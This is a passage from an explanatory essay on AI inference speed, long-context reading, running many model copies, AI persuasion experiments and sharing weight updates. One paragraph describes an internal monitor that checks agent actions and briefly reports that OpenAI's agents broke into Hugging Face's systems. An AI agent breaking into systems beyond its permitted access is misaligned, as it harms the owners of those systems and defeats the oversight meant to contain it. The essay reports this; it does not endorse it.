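Using more than 26 chips makes the model slower, so spending more on these chips would not increase the maximum rate. By the same method, Erdil calculates a maximum of 966 tokens a second for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and, if an unofficial description of its design is correct, 56 for GPT-4. Real services were slower than the formula allows. In 2024, the fastest provider using Nvidia chips reached about 400 tokens a second on the 8-billion-parameter model and 150 on the 70-billion-parameter model.

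According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of this work for general readers, decoding speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth would only double the speed. Speed also falls with roughly the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times larger runs at about half the speed. If better models keep getting larger, this slowdown will offset part of the speed gained from faster chips.

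*Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports tests by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis that can be compared with Steinhardt's rule. In one configuration, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut output per chip from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Under the rule, this roughly tenfold gain in speed should have reduced output per chip by a factor of only 3.2, because 3.2² is about 10. The actual reduction was about 30-fold, which under the rule should have allowed a 900-fold gain in speed.

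Much of the shortfall arises because ordinary software runs a model as thousands of small programs that the chip must start and stop. Shan and colleagues tested TileRT, which turns the whole decoding process into one program that stays on the chip. On a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, it ran GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, at 494 tokens a second for a single user with short inputs, and at 340 with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. GLM-5.1 uses only some of its parameters for each token and reads about 42 gigabytes of them at the precision tested. The server's memory delivers 64 terabytes a second, so the model could generate about 1,500 tokens a second if bandwidth were the only limit. TileRT reached no more than a third of that speed.

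TileRT also moved the trade-off, giving its user 2.2 times the speed of a conventional system while doing a third less work per chip. Steinhardt's rule would give almost exactly the same speedup, since 1.5² is 2.25. But the two systems used different chips and software, so the match is a coincidence, and the gain is better evidence of how much careful programming can still improve performance. Another drawback of TileRT's approach is that each server handles only one request at a time.

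### Memory on the chip, and more than one token per pass

Several companies now store a model's parameters in SRAM, which is memory on the processor. SRAM delivers data far faster than the memory stacked beside an ordinary AI chip, but it takes up much more space. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips that use SRAM. Each chip holds only about half a gigabyte, so a 31-billion-parameter model needs about 62 of them. A full rack can read 40,000 terabytes a second, compared with 3 terabytes a second for the chip in the earlier example.

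If those 62 chips could all read at once for every token, they would have enough bandwidth for about 310,000 passes a second. They can't come near that rate because the layers have to run in order and the chips have to exchange results. Nvidia has cut the delay between chips to 350 nanoseconds. At that delay, a 60-layer model with four exchanges per layer, the number in Erdil's formula, would need 84 microseconds per pass for the exchanges alone. That would limit it to about 12,000 passes a second even if reading took no time.

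SRAM's drawback is its low capacity. One of Nvidia's newest general-purpose chips holds 576 times as much memory as a Groq chip, and Tom's Hardware notes that a large model would need thousands of Groq chips across several racks. Nvidia therefore offers its rack of Groq chips for use alongside its ordinary chips, which handle prefill while the Groq chips decode.

Another approach is to get more than one token out of each pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it reads input during prefill. It keeps the draft up to the point where it would have written something else. For example, if the large model takes 10 milliseconds per pass, the small one drafts four tokens in 4 milliseconds, and each round yields three usable tokens on average, the pair writes about 214 tokens a second, compared with 100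 for the large model alone.

*Distributed Speculative Inference (DSI)* (2024) cites speed-ups of up to four times from such methods, with no change in output quality. The gain disappears if the drafting model is too slow or its guesses are too often wrong, so predictable text benefits most. Epoch AI expects these methods to roughly double the speed of large models at no extra cost, because each reading of the parameters and each round of delays covers several tokens instead of one.

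Diffusion language models start with a block of blank or random tokens and improve all of them together over several passes, rather than producing one token at a time. If a 500-token answer takes 50 passes, the model makes a tenth as many passes as an ordinary one would, although each pass involves more arithmetic. The passes still have to run one after another, and a model that uses too few may produce words that don't fit together.

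### The speeds of late 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, at up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the speed of its Standard service. The service runs on hardware from Cerebras, which makes each processor from a whole wafer of silicon, and at launch only selected customers could use it. Both speed figures are OpenAI's own maximums, and Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no way to work out how many requests reach them.

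Dividing 750 by 14 gives about 54 tokens a second for Standard, close to the 50 that Erdil calculated in 2024, although the chips and the model are both newer. Anthropic's models seem to run at similar speeds. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, a post on Cerebras's website, compares Ultrafast with speeds recorded by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and reports that it is 11 times faster than Claude Fable 5 and 5 times faster than Claude Opus 4.8 in its Fast mode. These ratios imply about 68 and 150 tokens a second. Both figures are rough, because the company selling the faster product chose the comparison.

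OpenAI also sells a Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, which runs at up to 2.5 times the Standard speed. If Steinhardt's rule held, Fast would cost about 1.6 times as much to provide as Standard, and Ultrafast about 3.7 times as much. If the trade-off that Shan and colleagues measured held across the whole range, Fast would cost about 4 times as much and Ultrafast about 50 times. Diario TI reported in August that OpenAI had not announced a price for Ultrafast. A price would be only weak evidence of which estimate is right, because Ultrafast runs on different hardware and Shan and colleagues think fast modes may carry higher profit margins.

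The highest independent measurement is for a much smaller model, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 31B. Artificial Analysis ran it on the Groq 3 LPX and recorded 3,431 tokens a second on a reasoning task with 100,000 tokens of context. The next-fastest public service reached 870. But according to Tom's Hardware, the tester sent 50 requests one at a time to a private service with no other users, while the public services were sharing their hardware among many customers. In its own demonstration, Nvidia showed 10,996 tokens a second on the same model, a figure its speaker described as self-reported.

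Cerebras (2026) claims that its new CS-4 machine generates more than 4,400 tokens a second per user when running GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It says speed varies with the model, the context length and how an operator sets up the service. Cerebras has reduced the delay between wafers from five microseconds to as little as two, which matters for models too large for one wafer.

Amazon followed in December with Trainium3SR, a chip with on-board SRAM for decoding. The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026) reports that Ergo, Amazon's new open model, writes more than 400 tokens a second on ordinary Trainium3 chips. According to the Czech magazine Computertrends, Amazon claims up to 2,200 tokens a second when Trainium3 handles prefill and the new chip handles decoding. This service, too, was a limited preview, and Amazon had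 not yet adapted its other models to it.

Amazon's claim is interesting because the model is so large. Head Topics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, about 35 times as many as Gemma 4 31B. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) lists 512 gigabytes of on-chip memory for a whole Trainium3SR system. Even at half a byte per parameter, Ergo would need 550 gigabytes, so Amazon presumably spreads it over more than one system. If independent tests confirm the speed, very fast decoding will no longer be confined to small models, though it will take a lot of hardware.

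### How many times faster than a person?

Dividing these rates by the earlier figures for inner speech gives them as multiples of human speed. The condensed count of 380 words a minute is about 8.4 tokens a second, and the expanded count of 4,200 words a minute is about 93 tokens a second.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Times condensed inner speech | Times expanded inner speech |
|---|---|---|---|
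| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard (implied) | 54 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 (implied) | 68 | 8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (vendor's maximum) | 750 | 90 | 8 |
| Ergo on Trainium3SR (vendor's maximum) | 2,200 | 260 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX (one request at a time) | 3,431 | 410 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on CS-4 (vendor's claim) | 4,400 | 520 | 47 |

A leading model at Standard speed thinks a little more slowly than a person by the expanded count, but six times faster by the condensed count. The uncertainty about how fast people think is therefore nearly as large as the gap between OpenAI's slowest and fastest services.

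The difference is clearer for writing. The average person types about 1.1 tokens a second, and even the Standard service writes almost 50 times faster. But much of what a reasoning model writes is intermediate steps. If these take up nine tokens in ten, the finished answer appears at 5.4 tokens a second, about five times the typist's speed. A model that needs thousands of words to work out something a person sees at a glance could lose even this advantage. And if an agent has to wait for its tools, a model that writes 14 times faster will speed up the whole job by less than 14 times.

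The evidence therefore gives Premise 1 real but limited support. OpenAI and Amazon both report large gains from running the same model on different hardware, which is the kind of speed-up the premise describes. In the Groq measurement, which does not rely on vendors, a modest model ran at tens or hundreds of times human speed under ideal conditions. Nothing on the market supports a factor of 10,000, let alone ten million. The speed-ups for leading models also depend on scarce machines, and most users of those models still get close to the Standard rate. At that rate, a model's clearest speed advantage is in reading.

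## How much a digital system can read and use

A person reading 250 words a minute needs nearly seven hours for a 100,000-word book. A language model can take in the same book in about nine seconds, but that figure covers only the first of four things "reading" can mean. The first is receiving the text, which means processing it into the model's cache. The second is finding a fact in the text, such as the date of a signature in the lawyer's case file. The third is reasoning over the whole file, which is harder because the answer may depend on many pages together, as when the question is whether two witnesses could have met. The fourth is learning something lasting, as a lawyer learns things from one case that she can use in the next.

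### Receiving the text

The nine seconds come from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026), in which developers of open-source software for running language models timed DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, on eight Nvidia chips. The model took 8.6 seconds to process 128,000 tokens and begin its answer, a rate of about 15,000 tokens a second. The developers reached this speed by splitting the text into chunks. Each chip holds only some of the model's layers, so the first chips can start on the second chunk while the later ones are still working on the first. Without chunking, the same step took 15.2 seconds.

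In tests tuned for total output, each user received 23 to 43 tokens a second, so the machine read roughly 350 to 650 times faster than it wrote for each user. Reading is faster because during prefill, when the model processes its input, the chip uses each weight it fetches for thousands of tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts the limit at about 145 tokens a second for writing to a single user and roughly 10,000 for reading.

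Total throughput can be higher still. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), each chip processed 26,156 input tokens a second, or about 700 books an hour. But each input was only 2,000 tokens long, so the 700 books would have to be split into 47,000 fragments, and the model would process each one without access to the others.

The disproportionate cost of long texts comes from attention, the step that relates each token to every token before it. A text of *n* tokens has about *n*²/2 such pairs, while the rest of the work grows only in proportion to *n*:

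prefill work ≈ *an* + *bn*²

Here *a* and *b* depend on the model. The 400,000-token case file is about three times as long as the text LMSYS used. Assuming the same machine could accept it, prefill would take 27 seconds if the first term dominated and 84 seconds if the second did.

A long text also slows down later output, since the chip must fetch the cache as well as the weights for every new token. *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models* (2026) calculates that for Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, the cache grows as large as the weights at about 73,000 tokens, which halves the output speed. The cache takes up memory too. DeepSeek-R1 stores 35,136 bytes for each token, so by LMSYS's estimate, one chip has room for about 40 book-length requests. The same space would hold 2,500 conversations of 2,000 tokens.

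Some designs reduce this computation by attending to only part of the text at each step. *Prefilling-dLLM v2* (2026) did this with a diffusion model and a 128,000-token input, and cut the time per output token from 1,190 milliseconds to 7. Prefill, the initial processing of the input, became only 3.1 times faster because the model still had to process every token once. The method is reliable only if the model attends to the right parts of the text.

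Reading is fairly cheap for customers. According to TecAdmin (2026), a website for system administrators, Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $8 per million input tokens for the flagship models they released in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, the book would cost about $1.07 to read. A second question about it can reuse the cached text, which lowers the input cost to between 3 and 5 cents.

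Both models accept about a million tokens, or seven and a half such books. GPT-3's context window in 2020 was 2,048 tokens (Tran and Saparov, *GraphNIAH*, 2026). Google's first million-token window came in February 2024, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). Windows grew almost 500-fold in those four years, but most leading models still accepted about a million tokens in late 2026.

### Finding a fact

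The standard way to test whether a model can find information in a long text is to hide a "needle", a short piece of relevant text, in a "haystack" of other text. Strong models now find a single needle almost every time. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered every single-needle question correctly in texts of up to a million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens, and GPT-5 answered 94% correctly at the million-character length.

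A harder test, MRCR, hides eight related items and checks whether the model can work out which one a question refers to. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports a score of 100% for texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, the range that the case file falls in. Between 512,000 and a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own figures, but the programmer Simon Willison thought they might mean that the company had overcome one of the persistent problems with long inputs.

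Independent tests of slightly older models show that this ability varied widely. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on eight kinds of task and averaged each model's scores over a range of text lengths. When they raised the upper end of the range from 128,000 tokens to a million, the overall score fell by an average of 24.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while one version of the Chinese model GLM-4.7 lost 60.5%.

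GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, but at least part of that drop occurred because facts it was asked to find had been removed from the text. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists GPT-5.2's window as 256,000 tokens, and Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model.

Extra text can make a model's answers less accurate even when everything fits in its context window. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered 176 questions about stories, each of which required facts from several places. It got every question right when it received only the relevant chapters, about 14,000 tokens, but 85% right when it received all the chapters so far, about 80,000 tokens.

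Selecting passages for a model risks leaving something out. *SagaScale* (2026) found that on novels averaging more than 250,000 tokens, models could do much better with the full text than with selected passages.

A model can invent facts as well as miss them, and in legal work an invented clause could do more harm than an overlooked one. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents and found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Much of the loss came from invented answers about things the documents never mentioned. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of invention rose from 42% to 54%.

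### Reasoning over the whole text

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) presents tests in which no passage contains the answer. In one, balls lie under cups and the text lists a series of swaps. Each swap is easy to follow, but a model that misses one will probably get the final positions wrong. Other tasks require tracking orders in a simulated market, or computer code through a long series of edits.

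At 512,000 tokens, five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were nearly perfect at recalling facts. But they often did no better than simple guessing strategies on the cups task, a similar task with piles of coins, and the market orders task. Some models' scores on the LEAPS tasks fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

Tran and Saparov found a similar weakness with real documents. Their texts describe scientific papers and list which ones cite which, and the model must say whether a chain of citations connects two of them. When the chain was 16 or 32 papers long, GPT-5.6 Sol and four other models did no better than chance, mostly because they answered "no". The texts contained every link the models needed, and Tran and Saparov think the models often stop searching too early. When asked to count all the papers connected to a given one, four of the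 eight models never got the right number.

Long chains of reasoning also reduce accuracy in shorter texts. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 stayed accurate on logic problems up to a depth of 16 steps and then declined, while Claude Opus 4.7 was close to chance at 22 steps. Deeper problems had longer inputs, but these stayed well within both models' context windows.

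The scores on the tracking tasks in LEAPS understate what an agent with the right tools can do with orderly data, because Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code. Such an agent could write a short program that follows the cups perfectly. But a case file is not orderly, and a short program can't work out from a thousand pages of testimony who knew what and when.

Without code, a model can write out each step. Some models in Yen and colleagues' tests tried this but used up their allowance of 16,000 extra tokens before reaching an answer, and doubling the allowance hardly helped. Writing out the steps also moves the work from prefill to decoding, so the model loses most of the speed it had when reading.

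Long inputs also seem to shorten models' written reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens when researchers added other text to a maths problem. On olympiad problems, accuracy fell by about 9% to 15%, depending on the model.

These results weaken premise 2 less than they seem to, for two reasons. First, neither LEAPS nor GraphNIAH included GPT-6 Astra, and a model that improved so much at finding items may also have improved at reasoning over them. Second, the tests lack a fair human comparison. Yen and colleagues say that a person could solve every tracking task with enough time. That is probably true of someone taking notes, but someone who read 512,000 tokens straight through without notes would surely lose track of the cups too.

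### Learning from it lastingly

After a model reads the case file, its information about the file sits in the cache. Once the service deletes the cache, the model handles the next request as if it had never seen the file. Its permanent knowledge is in its weights, which change only during training, and companies train their flagship models well before release. TecAdmin lists GPT-6.2 Astra's release date as 17 November 2026 and its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, as 18 May, so the model's knowledge was about six months out of date at release.

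*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared two sets of summaries of 25 well-known books by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one written with the full text in the context window and the other from the models' weights alone. The summaries written with the full text were usually better. But for a few works, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, the summaries from the weights were often better, presumably because the training data contained so much commentary on those works.

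Models can use new material while it remains in the context window, but this ability also declines as the material gets longer. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can apply knowledge they first encounter in the prompt. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks when the material was at most 4,000 tokens long, but 5% to 10% when it exceeded 32,000 tokens.

Developers partly get around the problem by letting a model look up what it read before, much as a person with no long-term memory might rely on a diary. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and can search the earlier text. OpenAI says this preserves details that repeated summaries would lose. *MSA* (2026) describes a research model that draws on a store of up to 100 million tokens, and reports that its question-answering score fell by only 8.8% as the store grew from 16,000 tokens to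 that size. Looking things up could be enough for facts, but it is a poor substitute for the judgement a lawyer gains from hundreds of cases.

### Data that people cannot read

Premise 2 also covers data that people can't take in directly, but there is often too much of it for a language model to read either. A human genome has about 3 billion letters. At one token per letter, it would fill 3,000 million-token windows and take more than two days to read at 15,000 tokens a second. A network connection that carries a billion bits a second delivers about 31 million tokens a second, at four bytes per token, which is about 2,000 times that reading speed. Even one microphone that records 44,100 measurements a second would produce data faster than the model could read it if every measurement were a token. In practice, other software has to filter or compress such data first, as it does for people.

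Some AI models can work out what compiled software does. Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that is very hard for people to follow. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out a program's core logic from the binary alone. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on its first try, while Astra solved 88.0%. When each model had up to four tries at a task, Sol's score rose to 68.7% and Astra's to 99.2%. Human specialists also do this work with the help of software tools, so Astra's result is not evidence of an ability that people lack.

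Models did much worse on market data. Yen and colleagues gave them long series of unlabelled financial measurements and asked which of five roughly equally likely ranges the next price movement would fall into. Many models barely beat simple baselines. Because the answer matched the last number in the series in two examples, GPT-OSS-120B answered with the last number and ignored the rest. This is a small example of Lawrence's worry that a machine with high bandwidth may never form a deeper model of what it takes in.

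Yen and colleagues used both market data and data with patterns they had built in, such as the habits of simulated rock-paper-scissors players. Failure on market data alone would be weak evidence that a model can't learn patterns, because prices may contain very little that anyone could predict. Scores on the pattern-learning tasks as a group rose a little and then fell as the input grew, even though more examples should make a pattern easier to learn.

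### How much of the advantage survives

A model can read a 100,000-word book in nine seconds, about 2,700 times as fast as a person who takes nearly seven hours, but this lead shrinks with every token the model has to write before it can answer. The table assumes that the model reads at the rate LMSYS measured and writes at 54 tokens a second, the implied Standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the person does all the necessary thinking while reading.

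| What the model writes | Total time | Times faster than a person |
|---|---|---|
| A few words | 9 seconds | 2,700 |
| One token for every ten it reads | 4 minutes | 90 |
| One token for every token it reads | 41 minutes | 10 |

At Ultrafast's maximum of 750 tokens a second, the last figure would rise to about 130. These figures don't account for accuracy, which is lowest on the questions that need the most written work. The system therefore keeps almost all of its advantage when the task is to look something up, and premise 2 is close to true for that kind of reading. When the answer depends on a long chain of details spread across the text, the system may still be ten to a hundred times faster, but that speed is of little use if the answer is no better than a guess.

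Many questions about a case file fall between these extremes. For those, a fast reader may do best to search all thousand pages for the forty that matter, and then reason over only those.

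## Acting through many channels and sharing between copies

Another way to handle a thousand-page case file is to divide it among copies of a model. Twenty copies could each read fifty pages and report what matters, as twenty lawyers could. But dividing the file makes it harder to work out whether two witnesses could have met. If one witness's movements are on page 40 and the other's are on page 700, no copy reads both, and the copies will find the answer only if their reports happen to include the right details.

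Premise 3 is that a digital system can act through many channels and in many copies at once, and that the copies can pool what they learn. Running many copies is already routine, but pooling is much less advanced. Copies mostly do it as people do, by writing things down and reading each other's notes.

### One system with many channels, or many copies with one each

A single system could attend to a hundred channels itself, so that information from one could immediately affect what it did in the others. Alternatively, a hundred copies could each attend to one channel. The copies would all have the same training, but none could see what arrived through the others' channels.

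Today's language models work like the call centre. When a chip serves a hundred users together, it applies the same weights to all their texts but keeps a separate cache for each user, and no information passes between caches. A chatbot with a million users therefore processes their conversations separately. If a thousand of them mention the same power cut, each copy has access to only one of those reports.

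One copy can handle several channels, such as messages, sensor readings and search results, but these all enter the same context window, and the copy usually writes its replies one token at a time. Suppose ten sources each send 100 tokens a second. A copy processing 15,000 tokens a second, the rate LMSYS measured, could easily keep up, but the input would fill a million-token window in about 17 minutes.

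If ten people wanted replies at once, they would also have to share the model's output. At a total of 54 tokens a second, each would get about 240 words a minute, which is still faster than a narrator speaks. But developers rarely build chatbots this way, because long, mixed inputs cost more and make models less accurate, and few users would want their messages in the same context window as a stranger's.

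### How many copies can run

Copies on the same chip share one set of weights, so an extra copy needs only memory for its own cache and a share of the chip's computing capacity. LMSYS estimates that a copy with a book in its context needs as much memory as about 60 copies at the start of a conversation.

Steinhardt estimates how many copies a developer could run from the computing power it used for training. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model for one token. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, so the same amount of computing would let the finished model process 900 billion. A person who thought at 380 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 266 million tokens a year. The sum is then:

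900 billion ÷ 266 million ≈ 3,400 years of thought

OpenAI could have used this to run 3,400 copies for a year each at human speed. That figure takes human speed to be 380 words a minute, which is the condensed count of inner speech. With the expanded count, it could have run only about 300 copies. OpenAI would also have had to take the chips away from other work, such as serving customers or training the next model.

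Chips are scarce as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Memory, which every additional copy needs, makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips.

### What slows each channel

What each copy can do also depends on what is at the other end of its channel. Online services limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, many websites block automated visitors, and a company may let an agent read its files but not change them.

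An automatic monitor checks every action by Anthropic's own agents before they take it, usually within seconds, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If those agents made all of the decisions, each made one about every 80 seconds, so a check that takes a few seconds would slow them only slightly. Such safeguards can fail, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

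Other delays come from slow machinery and from people, who read and type at their own pace however fast the model is. Two well-documented cases show how much these delays matter: a software project in which the copies mostly waited for computers, and a series of experiments in which they waited for people.

### Sixty-four copies and one engineer

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig and was tired of fixing memory errors that made it crash. In May 2026 he used Claude, Anthropic's model, to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler catches many such errors. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the job took 11 days and that he was the only engineer supervising it.

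Sumner first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Other copies of Claude then worked out when the program could safely release each piece of memory, and wrote the results in a shared table. After a trial on three files, Sumner started translating all 1,448.

The work used about 50 workflows, which are programs that hand out tasks to copies of a model and collect the results. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once in four separate working folders. In a typical group of four, one copy wrote code, two reviewed it for faults, and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

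The copies wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the writing stage took about two days, but nothing worked at the end of it. Most of the remaining time went into making the pieces fit together. The copies first had to clear about 16,000 compiler errors and then get the program through its tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all the platforms he supports. Users and developers have since found 19 things that the translation broke, and his team has fixed them all.

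Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the copies finished 33 times faster, but more because there were many of them working long hours than because each one was fast. Three engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year put in 6,000 hours, while 64 copies running for 11 days put in almost 17,000. Each copy-hour therefore replaced about 21 minutes of an engineer's time, or somewhat more, since 64 was the peak number of copies and not the average.

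The copies also spent only a small part of that time writing. Together they produced 690 million tokens, or about 730 a second. Eleven copies writing without a break would have produced as much at 68 tokens a second, the speed implied for Claude Fable 5. Sumner used a pre-release version of that model for much of the work. The copies spent the rest of the time reading and waiting. They read 113 tokens for every one they wrote, and one slow search could freeze all reading and writing on the machine's disk for minutes because Sumner had forgotten to raise the disk's speed limit.

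The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or $27.50 for each hour of engineering it replaced. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it has an interest in a good result, and the figure of a year is only his estimate. The port itself is easier to check, because Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on it since June. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

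The task also suited many copies unusually well. They could translate most files separately, the old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and a test suite with more than a million checks revealed their mistakes. A company using 64 copies to design a new product would have none of these advantages.

### Thirty thousand agents

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has over 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work. That is almost 500 times as many as Sumner had at his peak. The count of agents comes from Anthropic, and what they do may differ greatly. One might be running a long experiment while another checks a single file.

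The company's progress has sped up by far less than that factor. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

These numbers measure different things. Agents could do many times more work without doubling the pace of progress if most of the extra work went into experiments that produced nothing useful. METR's figure also doesn't isolate the agents' contribution. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat 30,000 agents as 30,000 extra researchers. Anthropic says that Claude leads only 26% of its AI research and development work, and that people still supervise that part. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes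 over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company.

### Does persuasion grow with the number of conversations?

When copies of an AI system try to persuade people, they have to wait for those people to respond. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with almost 19,000 conversations, that measured how far one conversation can change someone's mind. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute.

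In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. The persuader was either an AI model or a person, and the participants weren't told which. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

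The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, so their effect was about one and a half times as large. No individual human persuader did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance.

Much of this lead came from throughput. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers then gave the debaters about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, and limited some of the models to human length and speed. These slower, briefer models no longer had a lead over the coached debaters, and they made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and the claims' accuracy made little difference.

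The number of conversations is a separate and much larger advantage. The median conversation lasts 14 minutes, so a human debater can hold about four an hour, and a million conversations would keep 125 people busy full-time for a year. About 2,800 copies of a model could hold the same number in a week of twelve-hour days. A faster model would hardly shorten that week, because an average person needs more than a minute to read a 294-word reply and then has to type an answer.

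It would be a mistake, however, to multiply the effect of one conversation by a million. A better estimate of the change in average opinion is:

average change = share of people reached × change per conversation × fraction that lasts

Suppose a campaign talks once to each of a million people in a population of ten million. If the conversations initially raise agreement by an average of 12.9 points among those people, average agreement across the population rises by about 1.3 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The campaign's lasting effect on the population average would then be about 0.2 points. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

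Talking to the same million people ten times might not be much more persuasive than talking to them once. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and people who already agree have less scope to change their views. A campaign would also struggle to reproduce the conditions of the experiments, in which participants were paid. Many platforms try to keep automated accounts out. If a rival campaign uses the same model to argue the opposite case, their effects may largely cancel out.

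Donations are easier to add up than changes in opinion. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by less than 7 pence. At that rate, a million conversations with the AI would bring in about £213,000 extra. But people may give away a bonus they have just received more readily than their own savings. And when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations no longer had a detectable effect, whether they had been with the AI or a canvasser.

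### Sharing changes to the weights

Having many copies could be a greater advantage if each one learned from all the others' conversations. Steinhardt credits Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, with the argument that this is possible. For each training example, the training program computes a small adjustment to each of the model's weights. If two copies start with identical weights and train on different examples, the program can average their adjustments and apply the result to both, so each copy learns from the other's examples too.

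People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so they have to put what they have learned into words. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each holds about 1.1 trillion bits. A person communicating 10 bits a second would need about 3,500 years to convey that many, while a network connection carrying a billion bits a second would need 19 minutes. This comparison overstates the difference, since most of those bits don't encode anything new and a good teacher can convey a useful idea in one sentence. But it shows why Hinton thinks sharing weights is a major advantage.

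Averaging of this kind is how developers already train large models. Thousands of chips work on different parts of the training data and combine their adjustments after every step. Steinhardt's proposal is that models could do the same after release, learning from their users as they work. His estimate for a model of 2030 goes as follows:

1. The computing power used for training would be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed.
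2. If training lasted at most 1.2 years, the developer must own enough chips to run 1.5 million copies at once.
3. Rounded down to a million copies, that gives a million days of experience every day, or about 2,500 years.

He reaches a similar number by estimating demand. In January 2023, about 13 million people used ChatGPT each day. If each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, ChatGPT produced about 50,000 person-days of text per day. A service with 20 times as many users would produce a million person-days per day.

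The first calculation leaves out the arithmetic needed for learning. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on one, so a copy that both works and learns needs about four times as much as a copy that only works. The same chips could then support about 375,000 copies, which together would gain roughly 1,000 years of experience a day.

A more serious objection is that a million similar days are not a varied lifetime. If most of a model's users want help with emails, its thousandth conversation of the day will teach it little that the first hundred didn't. Statisticians have a formula for this. If any two of *n* observations have a correlation of *r*, then for estimating an average they are worth only

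*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

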